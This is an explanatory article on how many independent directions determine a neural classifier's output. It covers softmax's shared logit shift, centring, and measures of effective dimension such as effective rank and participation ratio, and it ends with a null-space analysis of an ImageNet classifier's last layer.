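# How many independent directions determine a neural classifier's output

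## Logits, softmax and why K classes give at most K−1 directions

A neural classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed list of K classes: photographs into kinds of animal, say, or a passage of text into candidates for its next word. It works in stages. Layers of learned arithmetic turn the input x into a list of d numbers, the hidden features h. A last linear layer multiplies h by a matrix W with one row per class, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and so gives every class a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

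pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* uses the example of an image classifier that assigns logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 to cat, chicken and dog. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

A classifier with K classes produces K logits, but its softmax probabilities can vary in at most K−1 independent directions, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Softmax doesn't limit the size of this shared shift, so even with a thousand classes it could account for most of the variation in a network's raw logits. Anyone counting directions in those logits therefore has to remove it first.

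### Directions, rank and null space

A list of K numbers is a point in K-dimensional space, and changing the list moves that point in some direction. On a flat map, north and east are linearly independent because moving east never moves a point north. North-east adds no third independent direction, because moving north and then east leads to the same place. The points that can be reached from the origin by combining a set of directions form a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The dimension of a subspace is the largest number of linearly independent directions in it.

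A matrix maps each input vector to an output vector. Its rank is the number of independent directions in its output, and its null space is the set of input vectors it sends to zero. For example, when the sun is directly overhead, casting shadows on flat ground maps three dimensions to two, so the rank is two. Lifting an object straight up doesn't move its shadow, so the null space is the vertical line. The rank and the dimension of the null space always add up to the dimension of the input, which here is 2 + 1 = 3.

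### The shared logit shift

Softmax probabilities don't change along one direction in logit space, the one that shifts every logit equally. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies each exponential and their total by exp(c), so the factor cancels when softmax divides each exponential by the total.

Adding the same constant to every logit is the only change to the logits that leaves the probabilities the same. Dividing one probability by another cancels the softmax total and leaves pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ), so each difference of logits equals log(pᵢ/pⱼ). If two lists of logits, z and w, give the same probabilities, then wᵢ − wⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ for every pair of classes. Rearranging gives wᵢ − zᵢ = wⱼ − zⱼ, so w and z differ by the same amount for every class. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (Mao, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same result by a longer argument that uses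 the rank of a matrix. The proof in *AutoTool* (2025) shows that the constant is the logarithm of the ratio of the two softmax totals.

The logits (2, 1, 0) have exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 100 to every logit, to give (102, 101, 100), multiplies each exponential by e¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁴³, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Programmers rely on this when they subtract the largest logit before exponentiating to avoid overflow. Raising only the first logit by one, to (3, 1, 0), does change the probabilities, to about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

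### Counting with the centring matrix

The simplest way to remove the shared shift is to subtract the mean logit from every logit. Both (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) then become (1, 0, −1), their centred logits. In matrix form, centring is multiplication by

Π = I − (1/K)**11**ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and **1** is the list of K ones. Π sends **1** to zero and leaves alone any list whose entries already sum to zero. Every logit list splits in exactly one way into these two kinds of part; for instance (102, 101, 100) is 101 times (1, 1, 1) plus (1, 0, −1). So the null space of Π is a single line, and its output is the set of all zero-sum lists. Anyone writing down such a list can choose K−1 entries freely, after which the last has to make the sum come out at zero. The rank of Π is therefore K−1.

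Softmax uses all K−1 directions of the centred logits, because different centred logits always give different probabilities. Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, sets out how to recover the centred logits by taking the logarithm of each probability and then centring the result. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves the same inverse. For example, the logarithms of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and centring them returns (1, 0, −1). The count is "at most" K−1 because a particular network may not produce logits that vary along all of these directions.

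Counting independent contrasts also gives K−1. A contrast is a difference between two logits or, more generally, a weighted sum of logits whose weights add to zero. Ten classes have 45 pairwise differences, but the nine between class 1 and each of the other classes determine the remaining 36. The probabilities give the same count, because all K must sum to one, which leaves only K−1 of them free.

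The shared shift complicates attempts to explain a network's decisions. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, consider heat maps that divide each class's logit among the regions of an image, so that the entries of a map add up to the logit. Adding the same map to every class's map changes all the logits by the same amount. The probabilities don't change, but the maps may now highlight the water behind a bird instead of the bird. Setpal and Liu therefore subtract one class's map from another's, or subtract the average map from each, which applies Π to every region separately.

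### The same count from the softmax derivative

Calculus gives the number again, and something extra. The derivative of softmax is a K×K matrix that converts a small change in the logits into the resulting change in the probabilities. With p written as a column, the matrix is

diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiply it by **1**. The term diag(p)**1** is just p, and ppᵀ**1** is p times the sum of the probabilities, which is p again, so the result is zero. For any other change v, the quantity vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v equals the variance of v's entries when class i has weight pᵢ. Softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero, so this variance vanishes only if all the entries of v are equal. The null space is the line through **1** and nothing more, and the rank is K−1 at every finite setting of the logits.

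At the logits (2, 1, 0), the matrix has eigenvalues 0.371, 0.119 and 0, which are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. Two are non-zero, which matches K−1 for three classes. Both directions count equally towards the rank, but a small step along one moves the probabilities about three times as far as an equal step along the other. As a classifier becomes more confident, both non-zero eigenvalues shrink towards zero without reaching it, and even a large change in the logits can barely change the probabilities. For example, the logits (20, 0, 0) and (40, 0, 0) both put almost all the probability on the first class.

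*How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large difference in logits can have almost no effect on the predicted probabilities. It compares an exact and an approximate rule for updating beliefs about which of K hidden states a system is in. Both rules use the same K−1 coordinates. As the system switches state more rarely, the largest gap between the two rules' centred logits grows without bound. At an input where the gap grows without bound, the divergence between the two predicted distributions goes to zero. The number of available directions therefore gives little information about how much each one matters, which is why researchers also use graded measures such as effective rank.

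For a single training example, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p minus the target distribution. Both sum to one, so, as Beggas points out, the gradient sums to zero and has no component along the shared shift. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning covers the two-class case, where gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the two weight vectors. By the same argument, with K classes, plain gradient descent on this loss alone leaves the average row of W at its random starting value. This average row adds a shared shift to the logits that is unrelated to the task.

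### Other outputs have other counts

With two classes, the formula reduces to p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))), the sigmoid of the single contrast z₁ − z₂. The probabilities depend on W only through the difference between its two rows (University of Edinburgh, *Softmax regression* notes), and ordinary logistic regression fits that difference directly.

When several labels can apply to the same photograph, such as "beach" and "dog", the usual design gives each label its own sigmoid, qᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−zᵢ)), without dividing by a common total as softmax does. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes the output. The logits (2, 1, 0) give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, while (102, 101, 100) give three values indistinguishable from one. The derivative of the outputs with respect to the logits is a diagonal matrix with positive entries qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), so its rank is K, and moving the logits in any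 direction changes the output.

Softmax and sigmoid losses differ in whether training determines the biases uniquely. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) analyses an idealised network with equal numbers of examples per class and features that can take any values. If training puts no penalty on the biases, the minima of the softmax loss form a line along which all the biases change by the same amount. The sigmoid loss has a single minimum in the biases. A sigmoid classifier with K outputs can have at most K independent directions, but its last layer may be too narrow to reach that number. According to *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023), a full-rank K×K weight matrix makes all 2ᴷ yes/no combinations of K labels attainable, whereas a matrix of lower rank allows only some of them.

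Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the predicted label, which is the class with the largest logit. Multiplying all the centred logits by the same positive number doesn't change the label either, although it does change the classifier's confidence. For three classes, the centred logits lie in a plane, and this scaling moves a point directly towards or away from the origin. The label therefore depends only on the point's angle, a single number, rather than on the two numbers needed to give its position.

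Labels still need K−1 directions, not K−2, even though scaling the logits leaves the label unchanged. With three classes, the bearings cover the whole plane, and no line in it allows movement that always preserves the label. In general, any change v that is not a shared shift must raise some class i relative to some class j. If i and j are far ahead of the rest and j leads i slightly, a small step along v makes i the top class. Scaling therefore removes a degree of freedom but not a linear direction. Other changes besides shared shifts and scaling can also preserve a label. For example, (2, −1, −1) and (2, 0, −2) have different bearings, but both select class 1.

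### Where the directions are

The K−1 limit predates neural networks and also appears in discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher developed for two classes and C. R. Rao extended to several. The linear version models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same shape for every class. After a rescaling that makes the clouds round, it assigns a new point to the class with the nearest mean, adjusting for how common each class is. scikit-learn's *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* explains the limit geometrically. Two means lie on a line, three lie on a plane, and K lie in a flat subspace of at most K−1 dimensions. Moving a point at right angles to that subspace changes its squared distance from every mean by the same amount. Like adding the same number to every logit, this leaves the classifier's output unchanged, so projecting the data onto the subspace loses nothing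 the classifier uses.

Here, however, the K−1 directions are in the input space, and only because the clouds share a shape, which makes the score differences linear in the input. If the clouds have different shapes, the boundaries become curved and the argument fails. The bound always holds for logits under softmax, but whether it holds in another space depends on the map from that space to the logits.

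The class probabilities depend on the hidden features just before the last layer only through the matrix ΠW, whose rank is at most the smaller of K−1 and the number of features d. Two feature vectors get identical probabilities if their difference lies in the null space of ΠW. With 2,048 features and ten classes, that null space has at least 2,039 dimensions, and Mao and colleagues point out that features may differ within it even between examples of the same class. The features of a ten-class network can therefore vary in far more than nine directions, although at most nine affect its output.

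The bound of K−1 directions also holds for inputs if the logits are linear in the input. In *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (2023), the matrix of second derivatives that softmax contributes in input space has rank at most K−1. In a nonlinear network, the bound holds only at one point at a time. For example, two classes could be the inside and outside of a sphere in 100 dimensions, with the contrast z₁ − z₂ equal to the squared distance from the centre minus one. At any point except the centre, the contrast changes fastest straight outwards. That direction is different at each point on the sphere, so all 100 dimensions matter over the whole sphere. Measurements that pool gradients over a dataset can therefore find more than K−1 input directions.

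The count is different again for parameters. Adding the same row to every row of W leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *Fisher Width* (2026) notes. That row has d free entries, so d independent directions in weight space have no effect on the output. For example, a linear softmax classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, has 784 inputs, ten classes and 7,840 weights. Its weight space has 784 independent directions that have no effect and 7,056 that can change the probabilities, but only through nine independent contrasts between logits.

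## How a spectrum is summarised as an effective dimension

The softmax function limits every network with K classes to at most K−1 independent directions, but the number a particular network uses has to be measured. A researcher runs the network on N examples and puts the centred logits in a table with one row per example and one column per class. The table's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how far the logits spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The list of these values is the table's spectrum, and hidden features, weights and gradients have spectra too. An effective dimension summarises a spectrum as a single number.

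The exact rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values, is a poor measure of effective dimension for measured data. Suppose the centred logits of a ten-class network varied along only four directions. Rounding error would turn the other singular values from zero into about 10⁻⁶, and the computed rank would be nine or more. Random noise has the same effect, because it almost never lies exactly inside a smaller subspace.

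### Four measures

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, a signal-processing paper of 2007, replaced the count with a continuous quantity. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, take the entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiate:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. If n shares are equal, their entropy is log n, and exponentiating gives back n. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, points out that ecologists have used the same idea for decades to calculate an "effective number of species". A forest with ten tree species has an effective number close to one if nearly all its trees belong to a single species.

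The participation ratio uses the squares of the singular values, λᵢ = σᵢ². If each column of the table has a mean of zero, these squares are proportional to the eigenvalues of the table's covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal directions.

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows why the participation ratio is less sensitive to small eigenvalues than the exact rank. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both measures give D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank to D+1 but changes the participation ratio only in proportion to that eigenvalue's size.

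The stable rank compares the total with the largest eigenvalue alone:

stable rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / λ₁

The threshold rank is the smallest number m for which λ₁ + … + λₘ reaches a chosen share of the total, such as 95%. It is easy to explain, but it changes only in whole numbers and depends on the share chosen. Del Giudice says the usual 80% and 90% rules are often arbitrary.

### What effective rank preserves

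Roy and Vetterli prove that effective rank lies between one and the exact rank. It equals one only if there is a single non-zero singular value, and it equals the rank only if all the non-zero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a constant or rotating its rows or columns doesn't change the effective rank.

One example is a 4×4 correlation matrix for four variables arranged in a ring, with correlation ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposite variables. Its rank is four for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1. Its effective rank is also four at ρ = 0, but falls to about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9.

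Because the effective rank changes smoothly, an algorithm can minimise it. Roy and Vetterli tried this on a problem in which the right value of a parameter reduces a 3×3 matrix to rank two. Without noise, minimising either the smallest singular value or the effective rank gave the right parameter, about 1.04. With a little noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels), only the effective rank was still useful.

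Unlike the exact rank, effective rank depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Stretching one axis tenfold turns singular values of (1, 1) into (10, 1). The rank is still two, but the effective rank drops to about 1.36. This is a problem for hidden features, because multiplying one feature by ten and dividing the matching column of W by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but generally changes the spectra of both the features and W. The scale of logits is less arbitrary, since a difference of one between two logits always corresponds to a factor of e between their probabilities. Del Giudice advises standardising variables whose units are arbitrary and always stating which matrix the eigenvalues came from.

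Roy and Vetterli also interpret the effective rank in terms of compression, using a 1960 theorem by L. L. Campbell. The argument uses R independent random vectors, each with M components, whose variances along their principal directions are the singular values. Multiplying together one component from each vector, in every possible combination, gives an array described by Mᴿ coefficients, most of which are negligible. The number of coefficients needed for an accurate approximation grows like the effective rank to the power R, so the effective rank is the average number of coefficients per vector worth keeping. In a table of logits, though, the variances are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so the compression argument applies to shares computed from the squares.

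### One family of formulas

Del Giudice shows that the entropy measure and the participation ratio belong to a single family, based on the generalised entropies of Alfréd Rényi. For shares pᵢ that add up to one, its members are

n_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, the formula counts the non-zero shares, which gives the exact rank. As q approaches 1, it approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy. At q = 2, it is 1/Σpᵢ², which is the participation ratio if the shares come from the eigenvalues. As q grows without limit, it approaches one divided by the largest share, which for eigenvalues is the stable rank. Raising q gives more weight to the largest shares, so the result never rises.

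The choice of q can greatly change the effective dimension. Del Giudice applied the formulas to the correlations among 30 personality traits, using questionnaires from 617,180 people in the United States. The effective dimension was 17.47 with ordinary entropy, 10.78 with q = 2, and 4.44 with the largest eigenvalue alone. Del Giudice recommends ordinary entropy for general use and q = 2 as a reasonable lower bound, and considers the largest-eigenvalue measure too insensitive for most purposes.

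Separately, the shares can be computed from either the singular values or their squares. Squaring makes an uneven list more uneven, so for any q above zero it lowers the effective dimension unless the non-zero values are all equal. Roy and Vetterli's formula accepts any matrix. It uses the singular values σ when applied to a table of data, but σ² when applied to the covariance matrix of the same data, because the singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues. Two papers can therefore apply the same formula to the same data and report different numbers.

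### What a shared shift does to the numbers

If a three-class network's centred logits have singular values (1, 1), the two possible contrasts vary equally and every measure gives an effective dimension of two. Suppose the researcher forgets to centre the logits, and they contain a shared shift of size 10 that varies across examples and is uncorrelated with the contrasts. The singular values become (10, 1, 1), although the probabilities do not change.

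| Measure | Computed from | (1, 1) | (10, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | σ | 2 | 3 |
| Effective rank | σ | 2 | 1.76 |
| Participation formula | σ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Exponential of entropy | σ² | 2 | 1.12 |
| Participation ratio | σ² | 2 | 1.04 |
| Stable rank | σ² | 2 | 1.02 |
| Threshold rank at 95% | σ² | 2 | 1 |

For singular values of 10, 1 and 1, the shares are 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12. Their entropy is about 0.566, so the effective rank is exp(0.566), or about 1.76. The eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 1, so the participation ratio is 102²/10,002, or about 1.04. The threshold rank is one because the first eigenvalue is 98% of the total. It would be two at a threshold of 99% and three at 99.5%.

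If the logits are not centred, the exact rank is too high and the graded measures are too low. The graded measures are close to one because a single direction dominates the spectrum, even though that direction has no effect on the probabilities. A smaller shift in the logits can give the right answer by accident. For example, singular values of (2, 1, 1) give a participation ratio of 6²/18 = 2, which is also the value after centring. A plausible value therefore doesn't show that the logits were centred correctly.

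Many analyses subtract a mean, but usually the wrong one for this purpose. Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting each unit's mean over all inputs, the common practice, from subtracting each input's mean over all units. For a table of logits, only the second is multiplication by Π. The first removes a shift shared by all of an example's logits only if that shift is the same for every example.

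Any count based on a share of a total has a similar weakness, because it depends on how the total is defined. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted how many of a language model's internal components carry a single next-word prediction. When Oskin divided by the sum of the absolute contributions, the count was between 3,000 and 200,000, depending on the model. But many contributions cancel each other out. When Oskin divided by the net contribution instead, 53 components were enough to carry 90% of a prediction in the main model studied.

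### Small samples and noise

Even with the right matrix and a clearly stated formula, the estimate can be badly wrong if there are too few examples. Del Giudice explains that a sample's large eigenvalues tend to be larger than the population's and its small ones smaller, which makes the spectrum look too uneven and the effective dimension too low. The error is worst when the true spectrum is nearly flat and when there are about as many variables as observations, or more. It also biases comparisons between groups of different sizes, because the smaller group will tend to have the lower estimated dimension.

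For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate size for this error. With N inputs and Q recorded units,

1/(measured value) ≈ 1/N + 1/Q + 1/(true value)

The reciprocal of the measured effective dimension is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of three numbers: the number of inputs N, the number of units Q and the true effective dimension. The measured value is therefore always below the smallest of the three. The approximation assumes that all three numbers are large and that no small group of inputs or units accounts for most of the activity. If the true value is 50, then 200 inputs and 100 units give a measured value of about 29.

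The 1/Q term is there because neuroscientists can usually record only some of the neurons in a brain region. It is unnecessary when a researcher has all the units of an artificial network. The remaining bias is small for the logits of a ten-class network, where a true value of 9 measured on 1,000 images is estimated as roughly 8.9. The bias is much larger for the hidden features of a language model, where a true value of 300 measured on 100 sentences would be estimated as about 75.

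Chun and colleagues correct the bias by rewriting the participation ratio as a ratio of two averages, each over products of four activations. In a finite table, some products repeat an input or unit where the formula requires two independent ones, and these products cause the bias. The corrected estimator leaves them out, which makes the numerator and denominator unbiased, although their ratio still has a small bias.

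The first tests of the estimator used artificial data with a true dimension of 50. One test varied the number of inputs with the number of units fixed at 100, and another varied the number of units with the number of inputs fixed at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range in both tests, with a very small bias in the smallest samples. Later tests used recordings of responses to natural images from the visual systems of mice, macaques and humans. Nobody knows the true dimension of these recordings, so the test was whether the estimate changed when only part of the data was used. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant, while the ordinary one depended heavily on the numbers of images and recording sites.

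The last test used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages and 4,096 units per layer. Nearly all of the correction came from accounting for the sampling of sentences, as expected when every unit is available. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, but it still showed the dimension rising towards the middle layers and falling afterwards. Comparing layers on the same small sample can therefore be reasonable even when the estimates themselves are inaccurate.

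Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate, because it adds some variance in every direction, which weakens the correlations among the variables and flattens the spectrum. The size of the effect depends strongly on the formula. Suppose the true signal has a variance of 1 in each of two directions, and noise adds a variance of 0.01 in each of 100 directions. The stable rank is then about 3.0 and the participation ratio about 4.4. The entropy formula gives about 13 if it uses the eigenvalues, and about 80 if it uses the singular values, as Roy and Vetterli's effective rank does, because taking square roots makes the small values relatively larger. The threshold rank at 95% is 85. For noisy data, Roy and Vetterli's effective rank can therefore be a much worse guide than the participation ratio, though it is still better than the exact rank.

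Chun and colleagues can also remove the effect of noise from the participation ratio, given two recordings of the same units responding to the same inputs. They take half of the factors in each product from each recording, so independent errors average out to zero. This doesn't remove errors that persist from one recording to the next, such as slow drift in the equipment.

### The Patnaik–Pearson dimension and softmax

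A recent measure applies the participation formula to the singular values without squaring them. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, first subtracts the mean of each column and then calculates

PP = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The idea came from TwoNN, a method that estimates dimension by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances tend to be more alike in higher dimensions. Hadfield used approximations by P. B. Patnaik and Egon Pearson to work out what TwoNN would give for a Gaussian cloud of points, and arrived at the participation formula. But the squared distances in Hadfield's model depend on the squares of the cloud's widths, and carrying those squares through the calculation gives the ordinary participation ratio instead. The link with TwoNN is therefore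 weaker than the derivation suggests, though the definition is still a valid member of the family, with q = 2 and shares computed from σ.

The measure is also very sensitive to sample size. Hadfield sampled token embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a 768-dimensional vector. As the sample grew from 100 tokens to 10,000, the dimension rose from about 84 (11% of 768) to about 650 (85%). This is partly unavoidable, since 100 points can't span more than 99 dimensions once their mean is subtracted. With the sample fixed at 512 tokens, the dimension fell from about 380 at the input to about 120 in BERT's last layer. In a small DeepSeek model, with 2,000 tokens, it fell from about 1,200 to 200 in the early layers and later rose to about 500.

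Softmax has no fixed effect on this dimension. Hadfield's measure doesn't change when the data are rotated, shifted or rescaled, but the output of softmax depends on all three. The effect can be worked out at two extremes, where the logits are multiplied by a very small or very large factor β before softmax is applied. When β is very small, every probability is close to 1/K and the derivative of softmax there is Π/K, so the deviations from 1/K are a scaled-down copy of the centred logits. In the three-class example, raw logits with singular values (10, 1, 1) would then give probabilities with a dimension of two. When β is very large, each row of probabilities has a one for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. If the network predicts every class equally often, subtracting the column means leaves K−1 equal singular values. The dimension is then K−1 whatever the spectrum of the logits, and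 reflects only the balance of the predicted labels.

Between these extremes, Hadfield ran simulations on random matrices with around a thousand rows and columns, setting β to one over the square root of the number of columns. Softmax typically raised small dimensions and left larger ones about the same. One way it can raise them is by bending straight lines. If the logits of a three-class network are always t times (1, 0, −1), for some number t, they lie on a line. The probabilities run from nearly (0, 0, 1) through (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to nearly (1, 0, 0), which aren't on a line. The probabilities therefore vary in two directions, even though the single number t determines them.

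### Effective and intrinsic dimension

The number of coordinates needed to specify a point in a dataset is its intrinsic dimension, which is one for the curve just described. Effective dimension is a different quantity that can be larger or smaller, and Del Giudice warns against treating it as an approximation to intrinsic dimension. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of one, but they vary equally in two directions, so every measure based on the spectrum gives two. Effective dimension is the smaller of the two in Hadfield's example of 1,000 points in a plane, which have a Patnaik–Pearson dimension of 1.514 because they spread further in one direction than in the other. The TwoNN estimate of their intrinsic dimension is 1.942.

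Data can have an effective dimension of two without lying in a plane. A cloud with singular values of (2, 1, 1) has a participation ratio of exactly two, but it is shaped like a rugby ball and extends in all three dimensions. Del Giudice makes the same point with a similar ellipsoid, and notes that a flatter, more disc-like one has an effective dimension of 2.5.

Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN, a method for estimating intrinsic dimension, greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy artificial data, because noise dominates the distances between very close neighbours. They got better estimates by applying their corrected participation ratio within a small region around each point and averaging over the points.

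A classifier can need more directions than its effective dimension. Imagine a network whose logits have a singular value of 10 along the contrast between dogs and vehicles, and 1 along the contrast between two breeds of dog. The participation ratio is about 1.02, but the network needs the second direction to tell the breeds apart. The participation ratio also depends on the dataset, because it is calculated from the variance of the logits over the examples. If the dataset contained only photographs of dogs, the first singular value could shrink and the participation ratio could rise without any change to the network.

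A low participation ratio doesn't mean that training succeeded. Oskin trained the same small language model eight times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The participation ratio of the early layers was between 98 and 107 in the five successful runs and between 30 and 46 in the three that failed.

### Counting interactions between inputs

One further quantity with "dimension" in its name has nothing to do with a spectrum. The ANOVA mean dimension (from "analysis of variance") measures how many inputs a function typically combines at once. It splits the variance V of the function's output into a part V_u for each set u of inputs. The part for a single pixel is the variance due to that pixel alone, and the part for a pair is what the two pixels add only in combination. The mean dimension is the average size of these sets, weighted by their variance:

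mean dimension = Σ |u| V_u / V

where |u| is the number of inputs in the set. A sum such as x₁ + x₂ has a mean dimension of one, however many terms it has. A product of d independent inputs that each average zero has a mean dimension of d. This isn't the number of directions that matter. The function (x₁ + x₂)² depends on only one direction in its input space, but it contains the interaction 2x₁x₂.

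Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, measured the mean dimension of a neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.5% accuracy. The network's input is an image of 784 pixels, which have more than 10²³⁶ possible subsets, but the calculation doesn't require examining each subset. For each pixel, they replaced its value with a new random one and took half the average squared change in the output. They then added up the results for all the pixels and divided the sum by the output's total variance.

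Before softmax, the mean dimension of the ten logits was between 1.35 and 1.92 for all 13 ways Hoyt and Owen generated the random pixels, so most of the variation in the logits came from pixels acting alone or in small groups. After softmax, the mean dimension of the probabilities was between 2.83 and 36.12 when they drew each pixel from images of a particular digit. They attribute the higher values to softmax exponentiating the logits, which turns sums into products that can contain interactions among many inputs.

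Some estimates of the mean dimension are impossibly high. It can't exceed the number of pixels, 784, but the estimate for the probability of the digit 1 was 936 with random black and white pixels and 4,109 with random greys. That probability hardly varied on such images, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The method also requires independent pixels, whereas neighbouring pixels in real handwriting are strongly related. Hoyt and Owen regard drawing pixels from images of one digit as the most relevant of their options, but the resulting images still don't look like real digits.

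The comparison before and after softmax also calls for caution because Hoyt and Owen used the raw logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount depended on the image in a complicated way, it could raise the mean dimension of each logit to almost any value. The range from 1.35 to 1.92 is therefore specific to this network's logits, and another network with identical probabilities could have a quite different range.

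## The last layer of an ImageNet classifier

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, is a standard classifier for it. The weight matrix W of the network's last layer has one row for each class and one column for each of the 2,048 hidden features. The biases are the same for every image, so W alone determines which changes in the features affect the probabilities.

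W has rank at most 1,000, so its null space has at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions. More than half of the independent directions in feature space therefore have no effect on any logit. ΠW has rank at most K − 1 = 999, so its null space has at least 1,049 dimensions. This null space contains every change in the features that leaves the probabilities the same.

### A head with three features

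Suppose the last layer of a classifier, often called its head, has three features and three classes, and the rows of W are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). The rows are linearly independent, so W has rank three and its null space contains no directions. But the third feature has no effect on the probabilities, because raising it by one raises all three logits by one. Centring subtracts the average row, (0, 0, 1), from each row. The rows of ΠW are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and its rank is two.

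Centring lowers the rank only if some change in the features raises every logit equally. A head with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) allows no such change, because its logits always sum to zero, so its rank is two before and after centring. If the 1,000 rows of ResNet-50's W are linearly independent, its features can produce any list of logits, including 1,000 equal ones, so centring lowers the rank from 1,000 to 999. Beggas proves that a head with K classes and no biases needs the full centred rank of K−1 to favour each class in turn while treating all the others equally.

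For a change v in the features, vᵀWᵀΠWv is the squared length of the resulting change in the centred logits. In the three-class head, WᵀΠW has rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The change (1, 1, 0) gives a squared length of 6, the equally long change (1, −1, 0) gives 2, and any change in the third feature alone gives 0.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 3, 1 and 0. The singular values of ΠW are the square roots of the non-zero eigenvalues, √3 and 1. They make up about 0.63 and 0.37 of their sum, so the effective rank is about 1.93. Without centring, the singular values are √3, √3 and 1, and the effective rank is about 2.91, of which the shared shift accounts for almost one whole direction.

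### Describing the null space in words

If the features of two images differ only along the null space of W, the images get the same logits. That is desirable if the difference is in background or pose, but it could also be a difference that should affect the answer. *Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Semantic Interpretation of the Null-space Geometry, for finding out which kind of difference it is.

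SING starts with the singular value decomposition of W, which for ResNet-50 gives 2,048 perpendicular directions in feature space. The rank of W is the number of these directions with non-zero singular values. Those directions span what Yadid and colleagues call the principal space, and the rest span the null space. Every feature vector is the sum of a part in each space, and subtracting the null-space part doesn't change the logits.

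Yadid and colleagues then translated both vectors into the space of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as vectors so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. For each classifier, they fitted a linear map from 10,000 feature vectors, drawn from all 1,000 classes, to CLIP's vectors for the same images. They computed two scores, both in degrees. The image score is the angle between the two translated vectors, and measures how much the content changes overall when the null part is removed. The attribute score is how much removing the null part changes the vector's angle to a caption such as "an image of a porcupine". They want a classifier to have a high image score, because many things about a porcupine's picture can vary without changing its class, and an attribute score close to zero, because the null space shouldn't contain information about the class.

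The comparison covered five networks pretrained on ImageNet or larger collections: ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet, BiT-ResNet and DinoViT, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. DinoViT had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score, and ResNeXt-101 had the lowest. DinoViT's attribute scores were typically below one degree in every class. ResNet-50's were larger and varied more between classes, with porcupines and sports cars among the worst. The two networks' class rankings were not significantly correlated, which suggests that the leaks come from the networks rather than the photographs.

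In another test, Yadid and colleagues moved the features of sports car images within the null space towards the caption "an image of a jellyfish" until the image score reached 40 degrees. The logits remained those of a sports car throughout. The angle to the caption changed by about 12 degrees for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, 11 for ResNeXt-101, 9 for BiT-ResNet and 5 for DinoViT.

SING can also show what is outside the null space. Of 30 concepts that Yadid and colleagues compared with DinoViT's features for Arabian camels, "desert" was the closest, and removing the null part of the features hardly changed the angle between them and the concept. Information about deserts is therefore in the part of the features that affects the logits, and the network may be using the scenery to recognise the camel.

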